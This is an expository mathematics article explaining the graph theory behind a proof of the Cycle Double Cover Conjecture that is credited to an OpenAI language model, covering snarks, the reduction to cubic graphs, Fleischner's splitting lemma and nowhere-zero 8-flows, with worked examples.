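# How GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra's proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture works

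## What the conjecture says

The cycle double cover conjecture belongs to graph theory, the study of networks of points joined by lines. It is the claim that every network without a bridge, a line whose removal would cut the network apart, has a collection of closed loops that together run along every line exactly twice. The conjecture first appeared in print in the 1970s, and over the following decades mathematicians proved it for many kinds of network but not all. In July 2026 the AI company OpenAI published a complete three-page proof found by its language model GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. *A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture* relies on two older results and otherwise uses little more than the addition of zeros and ones.

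### Graphs, cycles and bridges

A graph consists of finitely many vertices (points) and edges (lines), and each edge joins two different vertices. Two vertices may have several edges between them, called parallel edges. The degree of a vertex is the number of edges that meet there. A graph is connected if one can walk along edges from any vertex to any other. A disconnected graph consists of several connected pieces, called its components.

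A cycle is a connected subgraph in which every vertex has degree two, in other words a closed loop that never passes through the same vertex twice. Two parallel edges form a cycle of length two. A cycle double cover of a graph is a list of cycles, repeats allowed, in which every edge of the graph occurs exactly twice. A bridge is an edge whose deletion increases the number of components, and a graph without one is bridgeless. The theorem then takes one line:

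**Theorem.** Every bridgeless graph has a cycle double cover.

The list of cycles has to allow repeats. Carmesin's *The cycle double cover theorem* gives the example of the bowtie, which is two triangles that meet at a single vertex. The triangles are its only cycles, so its only double cover contains each triangle twice.

The conjecture must also exclude graphs with bridges, because a bridge lies on no cycle and so no list of cycles can cover it. To see this, suppose an edge e between vertices u and v lies on a cycle. If we delete e, the rest of the cycle is still a path from u to v, so any two vertices that were connected before remain connected, and e is not a bridge. Conversely, if e is not a bridge, some path still joins u and v after we delete e, and that path together with e forms a cycle. Every edge of a bridgeless graph therefore lies on a cycle. The difficulty is covering each edge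 exactly twice, since choosing one cycle through each edge already covers every edge at least once.

### Why even subgraphs are enough

An even subgraph is one in which every vertex has even degree. Every cycle is an even subgraph, but an even subgraph may also have vertices of degree four or more, and it may be disconnected. The whole bowtie is an even subgraph, since its middle vertex has degree four and the others have degree two.

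Every even subgraph splits into cycles with no edge in common. A walk can start at any vertex that has an edge and continue without turning straight back along the edge just used. It cannot get stuck, because every vertex with an edge has at least two. There are only finitely many vertices, so the walk eventually returns to one it has already visited. At the first such return, the stretch between the two visits is a cycle. Removing its edges lowers the degree of each vertex by two or leaves it unchanged, so what remains is again an even subgraph. The process can be repeated until no edges are left.

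It follows that any list of even subgraphs in which every edge occurs exactly twice gives a cycle double cover, because each subgraph in the list can be split into cycles. The OpenAI proof produces a list of this kind. A k-cycle double cover is such a list with at most k even subgraphs, which need not be single cycles. According to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, eight loops are always enough. This is true of even subgraphs but not of cycles. For example, a chain of a hundred triangles, each sharing one vertex with the next, needs two hundred cycles but only two even subgraphs (the whole graph, taken twice).

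Terminology varies between papers on the subject. *Exponentially Many Circuit Double Covers* (Hušek and Šámal, 2026) uses "cycle" for an even subgraph and "circuit" for a single closed loop, as many specialists do.

*Circuit Double Cover of Graphs*, Zhang's 2012 monograph on the conjecture, includes as an exercise a false proof based on the splitting argument. The proof replaces every edge with two parallel copies. All degrees are then even, so the doubled graph splits into cycles that together use each original edge twice. The mistake is that one of these cycles may consist of just the two copies of a single edge. In the original graph, this means walking along the edge and back, which is not a cycle. Even without finding this mistake, one can tell the proof is wrong because it never uses the absence of bridges, so it would also prove the theorem for graphs with bridges, where the theorem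 is false.

### Two easy cases

A graph is planar if it can be drawn in the plane without any edges crossing. The drawing divides the plane into regions called faces, including the unbounded region outside. In a bridgeless graph, the two sides of an edge always belong to different faces. If the same face lay on both sides of an edge, one could draw a closed curve that crosses the edge once and otherwise stays inside the face. This curve would separate the two ends of the edge, so the edge would be a bridge.

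The edges on the border of each face form a set. Every edge borders two faces, so it belongs to exactly two of these sets. Each set is an even subgraph, because a small circle around a vertex enters or leaves the face exactly where it crosses an edge of the face's border. The circle ends where it began, so it enters as often as it leaves, and the number of crossings is even. The faces therefore give a double cover. A cube, for example, has 6 faces with 4 edges each, which gives 24, twice its 12 edges. Sometimes the border of a face is not a single cycle. An introductory article in Parabola (2024) gives the example of a bowtie, where the walk round the outside visits the middle vertex twice and can be split into the two triangles.

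When a graph is drawn on some other surface, the borders of the faces may not all be cycles. For example, K4, the graph with four vertices and an edge between every two of them, can be drawn on a torus so that every face is a disc. By Euler's formula, such a drawing has exactly two faces. Their borders have 12 edges in total, since each of the six edges is counted once for each side. A cycle in K4 has at most four edges, so the two borders cannot both be cycles.

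The second easy case is that of cubic graphs, in which every vertex has degree three, that have a proper 3-edge-colouring. Such a colouring gives each edge one of three colours, say red, blue and green, so that the three edges at every vertex have different colours. Every vertex therefore has degree two in the subgraph formed by the red and blue edges, so this subgraph is a collection of disjoint cycles. The same is true for red and green, and for blue and green. Each colour appears in exactly two of these three subgraphs, so together their cycles cover every edge exactly twice.

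The edges of K4, with vertices 1, 2, 3, 4, can be coloured red (12 and 34), blue (13 and 24) and green (14 and 23). Red and blue form the cycle 1–2–4–3, red and green form 1–2–3–4, and blue and green form 1–3–2–4. Together, these three cycles cover each of the six edges twice. K4 is also planar, and its four triangular faces give a different double cover. In *Polyhedral decompositions of cubic graphs*, Szekeres (1973) observed that the two-colour cycles all have even length because the colours alternate along them. He also proved a converse, that a cubic graph with a double cover by cycles of even length has a proper 3-edge-colouring.

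*A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture by OpenAI* (Oum, 2026) credits another converse to the graph theorist François Jaeger. If three even subgraphs cover every edge of a cubic graph exactly twice, then the graph has a proper 3-edge-colouring. At each vertex the three subgraphs have degrees 0 or 2, and these add up to six, so all three degrees are 2. Each subgraph therefore leaves out exactly one edge at each vertex, and each edge is missing from exactly one subgraph. Colouring each edge by the subgraph that leaves it out gives a proper 3-edge-colouring. The same result holds for four even subgraphs, C1 to C4, because they can be reduced to three. The edges in exactly one of C1 and C2 form an even subgraph, as do those in exactly one of C1 and C3 and those in exactly one of C1 and C4. These three subgraphs again cover every edge twice. A cubic graph without a proper 3-edge-colouring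 therefore needs at least five even subgraphs to cover every edge exactly twice.

### Snarks

A snark is a bridgeless cubic graph that has no proper 3-edge-colouring. Some stricter definitions, such as the one in *Three-edge-coloring apex cubic graphs* (Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues, 2026), also require that a snark have no cycle shorter than five edges and that no cut of three or fewer edges separate two cycles. No snark is planar, which is equivalent to the four colour theorem, the result that four colours suffice for any map.

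The smallest snark is the Petersen graph, with 10 vertices and 15 edges. It has an outer pentagon with vertices v0 to v4 and five inner vertices w0 to w4. A spoke joins each v to the w of the same number, and each w is joined to the two w's that are two steps away, forming a five-pointed star. If this graph had a proper 3-edge-colouring, no colour could occur three times among the five outer edges, so one colour would occur once and the other two twice. We can then label the colours and vertices so that the outer edges, going round from v0v1, have colours 1, 2, 1, 2, 3. Each spoke must take the colour missing at its outer end, so the spokes at v1, v2 and v3 have colour 3. No edge of the star that touches w1, w2 or w3 can then have colour 3. Every edge of the star touches one of them, so colours 1 and 2 would have to alternate round a cycle of five edges, which is impossible.

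The colouring recipe fails here, yet the Petersen graph does have a double cover. It consists of the outer pentagon and five others: v0–v1–w1–w3–w0, v1–v2–w2–w4–w1 and so on round the figure. Together the six pentagons have 30 edges, twice the graph's 15. One can usually find a cover for a single snark by hand or by computer, but nobody had a method that works for all snarks.

No one could avoid snarks, because if the conjecture were false, a counterexample with as few edges as possible would have to be a snark. The argument for this starts with the reduction to cubic graphs. Zhang's book lists further properties such a counterexample would need, including a shortest cycle of at least 12 edges. Results like this narrowed the search but could not rule out a counterexample by themselves, because the shortest cycle in a snark can be arbitrarily long.

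*Graphs with the circuit cover property* (Alspach, Goddyn and Zhang, 1994) proved the strongest general theorem before 2026, which implies that every bridgeless graph containing no subdivision of the Petersen graph has a cycle double cover. A subdivision of a graph replaces some of its edges with longer paths. The theorem is about a harder problem, which prescribes separately for each edge how many cycles must pass through it. Two conditions are necessary: the numbers across any cut must have an even total, and no edge in the cut may account for more than half of that total. The paper showed that these conditions are always sufficient for exactly those graphs with no Petersen subdivision.

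The Petersen graph has no collection of cycles that uses each spoke twice and every other edge once. In such a collection, two cycles would pass through each vertex, both using the spoke, so every cycle would alternate between spokes and other edges. No two outer edges in a cycle could then share a vertex, so each cycle would contain at most two of them. It could not contain just one, because it would then have four edges, and the Petersen graph has no cycle that short. The cycles would therefore have to divide the five outer edges into pairs, which is impossible because five is odd. The six pentagons show that this obstruction disappears when every edge is used twice, but the methods of 1994 gave no way around it for larger graphs that contain the Petersen graph.

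In August 2026, Inoue and colleagues completed the proof of a 1966 conjecture that every bridgeless cubic graph without a Petersen subdivision has a proper 3-edge-colouring. Every snark therefore contains a Petersen subdivision. For cubic graphs, the 1994 result on double covers now also follows from the simple three-colour construction, but this relies on a long computer-assisted proof in the style of the four colour theorem.

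### Who asked the question

Szekeres posed the conjecture in 1973 as an open question about cubic graphs, and Paul Seymour stated it in 1979 for all bridgeless graphs. In 1978, Alon Itai and Michael Rodeh asked for a list of cycles that contains every edge once or twice, which is equivalent although it sounds weaker. In such a list, each cycle through a vertex uses two edges there, so the total number of uses at the vertex is even. The edges that occur twice account for an even number of these uses, so the edges that occur once do too. The edges that occur once therefore form an even subgraph, which can be split into cycles. Adding these cycles to the list makes every edge occur twice.

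OpenAI's paper names a fourth source, William Tutte, based on a letter he wrote to Herbert Fleischner in July 1987. Fleischner had asked where the conjecture came from. Tutte did not know, and thought it had been "well established in mathematical conversation long before anyone thought of publishing it". The closest work of his own that he remembered was a paper from the late 1940s on cubic graphs with 3-edge-colourings.

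In *Some Early Results by Tutte Regarding the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture*, Zhang (2026) prints the letter in full and argues from it that the problem is at least 80 years old, not 50 as the press reported. The letter is good evidence that the problem is older than its first appearance in print. It is weaker evidence for the figure of 80, since Tutte gives no date for those conversations and says he does not recall mentioning the conjecture in print. The published question is about 50 years old, and 80 is a reasonable guess for the problem itself, based on the date of Tutte's paper.

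### Arithmetic with bits, and the plan of the proof

The proof handles even and odd numbers by calculating in F_2, the set {0, 1} with ordinary multiplication and addition modulo 2, so that 1 + 1 = 0. A sum of ones is 0 when the number of ones is even. F_2^3, or Γ for short, is the set of the eight three-bit vectors, from 000 to 111, added coordinate by coordinate, so that 011 + 110 = 101. Every vector added to itself gives 000, so addition and subtraction are the same. The proof often uses the fact that if three nonzero vectors x, y and z add up to 000, then z = x + y and all three are different, because if two were equal, the third would be 000.

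The same arithmetic can describe 3-edge-colourings of cubic graphs. The three nonzero two-bit vectors, 01, 10 and 11, sum to 00, so if they are used as the three colours, the labels at every vertex add up to zero. Conversely, if nonzero two-bit labels add up to zero at every vertex, the three labels at each vertex must differ, so they form a proper 3-edge-colouring. The snarks are therefore exactly the bridgeless cubic graphs that have no such two-bit labelling. Three bits are enough for every bridgeless graph, and the proof starts from this fact.

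It is enough to prove the conjecture for cubic graphs. By a theorem from the 1970s, every bridgeless cubic graph has a nowhere-zero Γ-flow, which assigns each edge e a nonzero vector f(e) so that the three vectors at every vertex add up to 000. The proof replaces each f(e) with a pair of vectors that differ by f(e), chosen so that at every vertex each of the eight elements of Γ appears in either none or exactly two of the three pairs. For each element s of Γ, the edges whose pairs contain s then form an even subgraph. Since each pair has two members, every edge lies in exactly two of the eight subgraphs. Suitable pairs are easy to find at a single vertex, and they remain suitable if the same vector is added to all of them, but the pairs chosen at the two ends of an edge may differ. Finding added vectors that make the ends agree amounts to solving a system of linear equations over F_2. Such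 a system has no solution only if some of its equations add up to 0 = 1. That cannot happen here, because each edge that contributes to the sum does so once at each of its two ends, and 1 + 1 = 0.

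## Reducing the problem to cubic graphs

The labelling by three-bit vectors needs exactly three edges at every vertex, so the proof must first reduce the general case to cubic graphs. OpenAI does this in one sentence by citing Proposition 4 of Jaeger's 1985 survey. The step is standard but easy to get wrong. OpenAI's *Prompt Used for "A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture"* rules out any proof that works only for cubic graphs. It also calls for checks that no reduction has introduced a bridge and that no closed walk has been mistaken for a cycle. *Three-Bit Flows and Cycle Covers Part I* (Kintali, 2026) gives a direct construction that avoids both mistakes.

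### Replacing vertices with rings

Suppose that every bridgeless cubic graph has a cycle double cover, and let G be any bridgeless graph. If we allow loops, which are edges that join a vertex to itself, we can delete them first and restore them at the end. Each loop is a cycle, so we can cover it with two copies of itself. Deleting loops creates no bridges, because a path between two different vertices never uses a loop. We can also ignore vertices without edges. Every remaining vertex has degree at least two, since the only edge at a vertex of degree one would be a bridge.

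We now replace each vertex v of degree d with a ring, a cycle of d new vertices, and attach the d edges that met at v to the new vertices, one to each, in any order. If d is two, the ring is two vertices joined by two parallel edges. We call the edges from G "old edges" and the others "ring edges". Every new vertex has two ring edges and one old edge, so the new graph H is cubic. It has no loops, because each old edge joins two different rings. If G has m edges, its degrees add up to 2m, so H has 2m vertices and 3m edges, of which m are old.

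H is bridgeless if every edge lies on a cycle. A ring edge lies on its own ring. An old edge e lies on some cycle D of G, because e is not a bridge of G. The edges of D are all still in H, but where D passes through a vertex v, its two edges now end at different vertices of v's ring. We can connect these two vertices by going round the ring in either direction. D visits each vertex at most once, so the result passes through each ring at most once and is a cycle of H through e.

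### Contracting the cover

By assumption, H has a cycle double cover. Shrinking every ring back to a single vertex turns H back into G. If a cycle Z in the cover has no old edges, it is one of the rings and disappears. Otherwise it has at least two, because a cycle that leaves a ring along one old edge needs another to return. Between one old edge and the next, Z stays inside a single ring, so these two edges meet at a vertex in G. The old edges of Z, taken in order, therefore form a closed trail, which is a walk that returns to its start and uses no edge twice.

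This trail may not be a cycle, because Z can pass through the same ring several times and the trail then repeats a vertex. But a closed trail leaves each vertex as often as it enters, so its edges form an even subgraph, which splits into cycles with no edge in common. Each old edge lies on exactly two cycles of the cover of H. Each of those two cycles gives a trail in G that contains the edge, and exactly one of the cycles the trail splits into contains it. The new cycles therefore cover every edge of G exactly twice, which completes the reduction.

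Shrinking the rings turns each even subgraph of H into an even subgraph of G, so a double cover of H by eight even subgraphs becomes a double cover of G by at most eight.

### Two triangles that share a vertex

The bowtie consists of two triangles, cab and cpq, that share the vertex c. The degree of c is four, so its ring has four vertices, c1 to c4. The other four vertices have degree two, and each becomes a pair of vertices joined by two parallel edges. H therefore has 4 + 4 × 2 = 12 vertices and 18 edges, of which 6 are old edges and 12 are ring edges.

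Attach ca to c1, cb to c2, cp to c3 and cq to c4. This makes H planar, and its eight faces form a double cover:

| Cycles in H | Number of edges | After shrinking the rings |
|---|---|---|
| The rings of a, b, p and q | 2 each | Nothing |
| The ring of c | 4 | Nothing |
| ca, ab and bc, with c1c2 and one ring edge each at a and b | 6 | Triangle cab |
| cp, pq and qc, with c3c4 and one ring edge each at p and q | 6 | Triangle cpq |
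| All six old edges, with c2c3, c4c1 and the other ring edges at a, b, p and q | 12 | Closed trail c–a–b–c–p–q–c |

The lengths add up to 36, twice the number of edges. The longest cycle passes through the ring of c twice, so it shrinks to a trail that visits c twice. This trail splits into the two triangles. The result contains each triangle twice, as a double cover requires.

### Fleischner's splitting lemma

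The cubic graph in this example becomes disconnected if we delete the old edges ca and cb. Oum's reduction also gets rid of such 2-edge cuts. The resulting graphs are cubic and 3-edge-connected, meaning they stay connected if we delete any two edges. Zhang traces reductions of this kind to Seymour's 1979 paper.

Suppose the conjecture is false, and let G be a counterexample with as few edges as possible. Every bridgeless graph with fewer edges then has a double cover. So G is connected and has no loops, since otherwise we could cover its pieces separately.

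Suppose that deleting two edges e1 and e2 disconnects G. Contracting e1 merges its ends into a single vertex w. This cannot create a bridge, because every cut of the smaller graph is also a cut of G, so the smaller graph has a double cover. A cycle in this cover that uses e2 crosses the cut and can return only through w. When we separate the ends of e1 again, we can insert e1 into the cycle there. A cycle that avoids e2 stays on one side and needs no change. Exactly two cycles use e2, so exactly two now use e1, and G has a double cover after all. If e1 and e2 are parallel, e2 becomes a loop, and we replace the two copies of this loop with two copies of the cycle formed by e1 and e2. G must therefore be 3-edge-connected, so every vertex has degree at least three.

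We still have to exclude vertices of degree four or more. Splitting two edges va and vb off a vertex v means deleting them and adding a new edge ab. The new graph has one edge fewer than G, so if it is bridgeless, it has a double cover. Replacing the edge ab in that cover with the path a–v–b gives closed trails in G, which split into cycles, so G has a double cover too.

The difficulty is that splitting may create a bridge. Take the bowtie with an extra edge ap. If we split ca and cb off c, the edge ap becomes the only connection between {a, b} and {c, p, q}. If we split off cb and cp instead, we get the cycle c–a–b–p–q with the extra edge ap across it, which has no bridge. A lemma of Herbert Fleischner, to whom Tutte wrote his letter about the conjecture, guarantees that a good choice exists:

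**Splitting lemma.** Let G be a connected bridgeless graph, and let e1, e2 and e3 be edges from a vertex v to v1, v2 and v3. If G stays connected when we delete all three edges, then splitting off e1 and e2, or splitting off e2 and e3, gives a connected bridgeless graph.

Oum quotes the lemma without proof, but the proof is short. Suppose both splits fail. Both new graphs are connected, because G stays connected when e1, e2 and e3 are deleted, so both have a bridge. After we split off e1 and e2, let X be the set of vertices on the side of the bridge that does not contain v. Only one edge now leaves X, but at least two leave it in G. Splitting reduces the number of edges leaving X only if v1 and v2 are both in X, and then it reduces it by two. So exactly three edges leave X in G: e1, e2 and a third edge f. Deleting these three edges disconnects G, so f is not e3, and v3 is therefore outside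 X. By the same reasoning, the other split gives a set Y that contains v2 and v3 but not v or v1, and the edges leaving Y in G are e2, e3 and another edge g.

The sets X and Y divide the vertices into four groups: those only in X (such as v1), those in both (such as v2), those only in Y (such as v3) and those in neither (such as v). Any edge between different groups leaves X or Y, so it is one of e1, e2, e3, f and g. The groups of v1, v2 and v3 each meet only one of e1, e2 and e3. Since G has no bridge, each of these groups must also contain an end of f or g. The group of v must contain one too, because G stays connected without e1, e2 and e3. Two edges have only four ends, so f and g join the four groups in pairs. Two groups lie inside X and two outside. Since f joins a group inside X to one outside, g must join the other two, so g also leaves X. But e1, e2 and f are the only edges that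 leave X, and this contradiction proves the lemma.

In a 3-edge-connected graph, every vertex v of degree at least four has three edges that satisfy the lemma's condition. If the graph without v is connected, one edge is enough to attach v to it, which leaves at least three edges to choose from. If the graph without v has several components, each has at least three edges to v and one is enough to attach it, which leaves at least two spare edges per component and at least four in total. The smallest counterexample G therefore has no vertex of degree four or more, so it is cubic.

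The extra connectivity makes the next step of the proof easier. A spanning tree is a connected subgraph that contains every vertex and no cycle. Every 3-edge-connected graph has three spanning trees with no edge common to all three, and Oum uses them to build the nowhere-zero flow directly. Graphs with 2-edge cuts may not have three such trees. In a cycle of four edges, for example, each spanning tree leaves out only one edge, so any three share an edge. OpenAI instead quotes a theorem that provides the flow for every bridgeless graph, and the rest of its argument needs only a cubic graph without loops. Hušek and Šámal also assume 3-edge-connectivity when they prove that cubic graphs with no cycle shorter than 16 edges have exponentially many cycle double covers.

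### What a smallest counterexample would have looked like

Jaeger observed that a smallest counterexample is cubic and has no proper 3-edge-colouring, so it is a snark. *A survey of the cycle double cover conjecture* (Chan, 2009) follows his argument and shows that the graph also has no 3-edge cut other than the three edges at a vertex.

To see why, suppose there is such a cut, and contract each side in turn to a single vertex. This gives two smaller bridgeless graphs, each with a double cover. At a vertex with edges x, y and z, the cycles of a double cover must pass through once along x and y, once along y and z, and once along x and z, because no other combination uses each edge twice. The two covers therefore cross the cut in the same way, so we can join their cycles there to get a double cover of the original graph. In particular, a smallest counterexample has no triangles, because three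 edges connect a triangle to the rest of a cubic graph.

Ruling out longer cycles took more work. Zhang (2012) gives the history in the chapter *Girth, embedding, small cover*. Luis Goddyn showed that the shortest cycle in a smallest counterexample has at least 7 edges, McGuinness raised this to 8, and Goddyn then proved 9 and announced 10. Andreas Huck reached 12 in 2000 with a computer search. In 1996, Martin Kochol showed that the shortest cycle in a snark can be arbitrarily long. This disproved a conjecture by Jaeger and Swart that every snark has a cycle with at most 6 edges, which, together with Goddyn's first bound, would have proved the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture.

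Huck's bound implies that a smallest counterexample would have at least 126 vertices. Counting outwards from the two ends of any edge gives five layers of 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 vertices. These vertices are all different, because a repeated vertex would create a cycle of at most 11 edges, which the bound rules out. Adding the two ends of the edge gives 126.

Complete computer searches covered only graphs much smaller than this. In *Generation and Properties of Snarks*, Brinkmann, Goedgebeur and colleagues listed every snark with up to 36 vertices. The 60,167,732 snarks with exactly 36 vertices took about 73 years of processor time. Several stronger versions of the conjecture held for every snark on the list. This supported those versions but added little evidence for the conjecture itself, because every listed snark has a cycle of at most six edges and so could not have been a smallest counterexample.

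All the snarks on the list also have oddness 2. Every bridgeless cubic graph has a set of disjoint cycles that together visit all its vertices, and its oddness is the smallest possible number of odd cycles in such a set. Zhang's monograph shows that a smallest counterexample would need an oddness of at least 6. It would also have no path through all its vertices.

Work on these restrictions continued until shortly before the proof. In *Cycle separating cuts in possible counterexamples to the cycle double cover*, Máčajová, Mazzuoccolo and Tabarelli (2026) studied 4-edge cuts with a cycle on each side. A double cover can cross the four edges in ten patterns, and each side of the cut allows only some of them. Of the 524,800 conceivable combinations for the two sides, only one could occur in a smallest counterexample, up to the numbering of the edges. They conjectured that this one was also impossible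 but could not prove it.

OpenAI's proof uses none of these restrictions. It mentions Jaeger's observation about snarks, but the argument is the same for every bridgeless cubic graph without loops, whether or not it has a 3-edge-colouring. If the graph has one, suitable pairs of vectors can be read directly from the colours. For two different nonzero vectors x and y, the red edges get {000, x}, the blue edges get {000, y} and the green edges get {x, y}, so each of 000, x and y appears exactly twice at every vertex. A snark has no 3-edge-colouring, so its pairs have to come from a flow.

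## The flow the proof starts from

The three-bit labelling that OpenAI's proof starts from is a flow. A flow gives every edge of a graph a direction and a value so that, at every vertex, the values on the outgoing edges have the same sum as the values on the incoming edges, as with water in pipes. The values can be integers or elements of any abelian group, a set whose elements can be added in any order and subtracted. A flow is nowhere-zero if no edge has the value 0. A nowhere-zero k-flow is a nowhere-zero integer flow whose values all lie strictly between −k and k.

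The choice of directions does not affect whether such a flow exists, because we can reverse an edge and change the sign of its value. In Γ, the group of three-bit vectors, every vector is its own negative, so reversing an edge leaves its value unchanged. We can also move all the terms to one side of the equation without changing signs. The condition is then that the labels at each vertex add up to 000, which is why Hušek and Šámal define these flows without directions.

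A similar rule holds for cuts. Take any set X of vertices and add up the label sums at all of them. The total is 000. An edge with both ends in X contributes its label twice, which cancels, so the labels of the edges that leave X also add up to 000. If only one edge leaves X, its label must be 000. A graph with a bridge therefore has no nowhere-zero Γ-flow. The theorem that OpenAI quotes says that bridges are the only obstacle:

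**8-flow theorem.** Every bridgeless graph has a nowhere-zero Γ-flow.

The theorem can also be stated in terms of even subgraphs instead of labels. In each of the three coordinates, the bits at every vertex add up to 0, so the edges with a 1 in that coordinate form an even subgraph. A Γ-flow is therefore a list of three even subgraphs, and it is nowhere-zero if every edge belongs to at least one of them.

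### Integer flows and the number eight

The theorem's name comes from Tutte's group-flow theorem. For an abelian group with k elements, a graph has a nowhere-zero flow with values in the group exactly when it has a nowhere-zero k-flow. Since Γ has eight elements, a nowhere-zero Γ-flow exists exactly when a nowhere-zero 8-flow does, and this case has a short direct proof.

Suppose three even subgraphs F1, F2 and F3 together contain every edge. We split each of them into cycles and choose a direction round each cycle. We then send four units round every cycle of F1, two round every cycle of F2 and one round every cycle of F3. The total is an integer flow. Its value on an edge is the sum of ±4 or 0 from F1, ±2 or 0 from F2, and ±1 or 0 from F3, so it lies between −7 and 7. The value is never 0. If it were, the F3 term would have to be even, and hence 0. The F2 term would then have to be divisible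 by 4, so it would be 0 too, and so would the F1 term. The edge would therefore be in none of the three subgraphs, which contradicts the assumption that they contain every edge.

For the converse, Kilpatrick (1975) describes a method of repeated halving in *Tutte's First Colour-Cycle Conjecture*. In an integer flow, each vertex has an even number of edges with odd values, so these edges form an even subgraph. Adding one unit of flow round each of the edge-disjoint cycles that make up this subgraph makes every value even, and halving the values then gives a new integer flow. The edges with odd values in the new flow form a second even subgraph, and repeating the process once more gives a third. An edge with an even value is not on any of the added cycles, so its value is only halved. In an 8-flow, every value is nonzero and smaller than 8 in size, so an even value becomes odd after at most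 two halvings. Every edge therefore belongs to at least one of the three subgraphs.

The usual proof of Tutte's theorem shows that the second flow exists but doesn't construct it from the first. *Lecture 5* (Goemans and Wei, 2009), a set of MIT course notes, gives explicit constructions for all finite abelian groups.

### Why eight is enough

In 1954, Tutte conjectured that there is a fixed k for which every bridgeless graph has a nowhere-zero k-flow. He also made the stronger conjecture that k can be 5. In 1970, the mathematician Henry Crapo wrote that the weaker conjecture had "remained untouched for 15 years now". Kilpatrick proved it with k = 8 in a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, and Jaeger independently published the same result in 1976.

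In 1981, Seymour lowered the 8 to 6. 4 is not enough for the Petersen graph, and whether 5 is always enough is still open. A 6-flow is also an 8-flow, because its values are all smaller than 8, so Seymour's theorem and Tutte's together also give the Γ-flow. Kintali derives it this way, but OpenAI calls the 6-flow theorem "stronger, but unnecessary here".

A 6-flow has no advantage here because the proof needs labels that are their own negatives, so one would have to convert the 6-flow into a Γ-flow. If every element of a finite group is its own negative, the group must have 2, 4, 8 or a higher power of two elements. With two elements, every edge would have the label 1, so every vertex would need even degree, which is impossible in a cubic graph. With four elements, a nowhere-zero flow on a cubic graph is a proper 3-edge-colouring, which a snark does not have. Eight is therefore the smallest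 size that can work for all bridgeless cubic graphs.

### Three spanning trees with no common edge

The proof of the 8-flow theorem is easiest for 3-edge-connected graphs, which is the only case that Oum needs. It relies on a theorem that Tutte and Crispin Nash-Williams both published in 1961:

**Tree-packing theorem.** A graph has t spanning trees, no two sharing an edge, if and only if every division of its vertices into m nonempty groups has at least t(m − 1) edges joining different groups.

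The condition is necessary because every spanning tree needs at least m − 1 edges to connect m groups. Proving that it is also sufficient is harder, and Oum quotes that result without proof.

Let G be a 3-edge-connected graph, and add a parallel copy of every edge. Divide the vertices in any way into m groups, where m is at least two. At least three edges of G leave each group, so at least six edges of the doubled graph do. Summing over the groups gives at least 6m and counts each edge between groups twice, so at least 3m edges join different groups. The theorem requires only 3(m − 1) such edges for three trees, so the doubled graph has three spanning trees with no edge in common.

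In G, these become three spanning trees T1, T2 and T3, which may share edges, but no edge belongs to all three because each has only two copies in the doubled graph. If G is cubic with n vertices, it has 3n/2 edges, so the doubled graph has 3n, and the three trees use all but three of them.

Kilpatrick and Jaeger first found the trees without doubling the edges. They used a theorem by Jack Edmonds about matroids, which generalise linear independence. Applying it requires checking that whenever deleting *a* edges leaves *m* components, 3(*m* − 1) is at most 2*a*. This is the same inequality as above, since *a* edges have 2*a* copies. Jaeger published the simpler argument with doubled edges in 1988.

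### From trees to labels

The edges outside T1 usually do not form an even subgraph, but adding suitable edges of T1 gives one. Adding any edge outside T1 to T1 creates exactly one cycle. Let F1 consist of the edges that lie in an odd number of these cycles. F1 is an even subgraph because each cycle contributes 0 or 2 to the degree of a vertex, and cancelling repeated edges in pairs keeps the degree even. F1 contains every edge outside T1 because each such edge lies only in the cycle it creates.

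Goemans and Wei find the tree edges to add by working inwards from the ends of the tree. They choose a vertex with only one remaining tree edge, and select that edge if an odd number of the edges selected so far meet at the vertex. They then remove the vertex from the tree and repeat until one vertex is left. That vertex must also have an even number of selected edges, since the degrees in any graph have an even sum.

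For example, take the path 1–2–3–4 as a spanning tree of K4. The edges outside it are 13, 14 and 24. Vertex 1 has two of these, so we leave out 12. Vertex 2 has one, so we add 23. Vertex 3 now has two, so we leave out 34. The result is the cycle 1–3–2–4–1.

We construct F2 and F3 from the other trees in the same way. For each edge e, the three bits of f(e) show whether e belongs to F1, F2 and F3. The bits in each coordinate sum to 0 at every vertex, so f is a Γ-flow. Every edge is missing from at least one of the three trees and belongs to the corresponding even subgraph, so no label is 000. This proves the theorem for 3-edge-connected graphs.

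We still have to extend it to all bridgeless graphs, which we can do one component at a time. Suppose that deleting the edges e1 and e2 disconnects a connected bridgeless graph. We contract e1. The smaller graph is still bridgeless, so by induction on the number of vertices it has a nowhere-zero Γ-flow. (If e2 has become a loop, it can have any nonzero label, because it contributes that label twice at its vertex.) We then restore e1 and give it the same label as e2. The labels still add up to 000 at every vertex except possibly the two ends of e1. On each side of the cut, the vertex sums add up to f(e1) + f(e2) = 000. Every vertex on that side other than the end of e1 contributes 000, so the labels at that end must add up to 000 too.

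### The flow on K4

In K4, the three edges at a vertex form a spanning tree called a star. Let T1, T2 and T3 be the stars at vertices 1, 2 and 3. No edge belongs to all three, since an edge has only two ends. The edges outside each star form the triangle on the other three vertices, which is already an even subgraph, so we do not need to add any edges.

| Edge | Stars containing it | Triangles containing it | f(e) | Integer 8-flow |
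|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | T1, T2 | F3 | 001 | 1 from 1 to 2 |
| 13 | T1, T3 | F2 | 010 | 2 from 1 to 3 |
| 14 | T1 | F2, F3 | 011 | 3 from 4 to 1 |
| 23 | T2, T3 | F1 | 100 | 4 from 2 to 3 |
| 24 | T2 | F1, F3 | 101 | 3 from 4 to 2 |
| 34 | T3 | F1, F2 | 110 | 6 from 3 to 4 |

At vertex 4, for example, 011 + 101 + 110 = 000. The last column comes from sending four units around the cycle 2–3–4, two around 1–3–4 and one around 1–2–4. The four units and the single unit run in opposite directions on edge 24, so the net flow there is three. Six units enter vertex 4 from vertex 3, and three leave for vertex 1 and three for vertex 2.

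K4 has 210 nowhere-zero Γ-flows. If edges 12, 13 and 23 have labels x, y and z, then 14, 24 and 34 must have x + y, x + z and y + z. All six labels are nonzero exactly when x, y and z are nonzero and distinct, which gives 7 × 6 × 5 choices. In 42 of these flows, z = x + y and only three labels occur, which makes the flow a proper 3-edge-colouring. The other 168, including the one in the table, have six different labels.

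### Lines of the Fano plane

The labels x, y and z at a cubic vertex are all different, and z = x + y, so they form a line of the Fano plane. We can take the plane's seven points to be the nonzero vectors of Γ. Its seven lines are then the sets of three points that add up to 000. Any two points x and y lie on exactly one line, whose third point is x + y. Each point lies on three lines.

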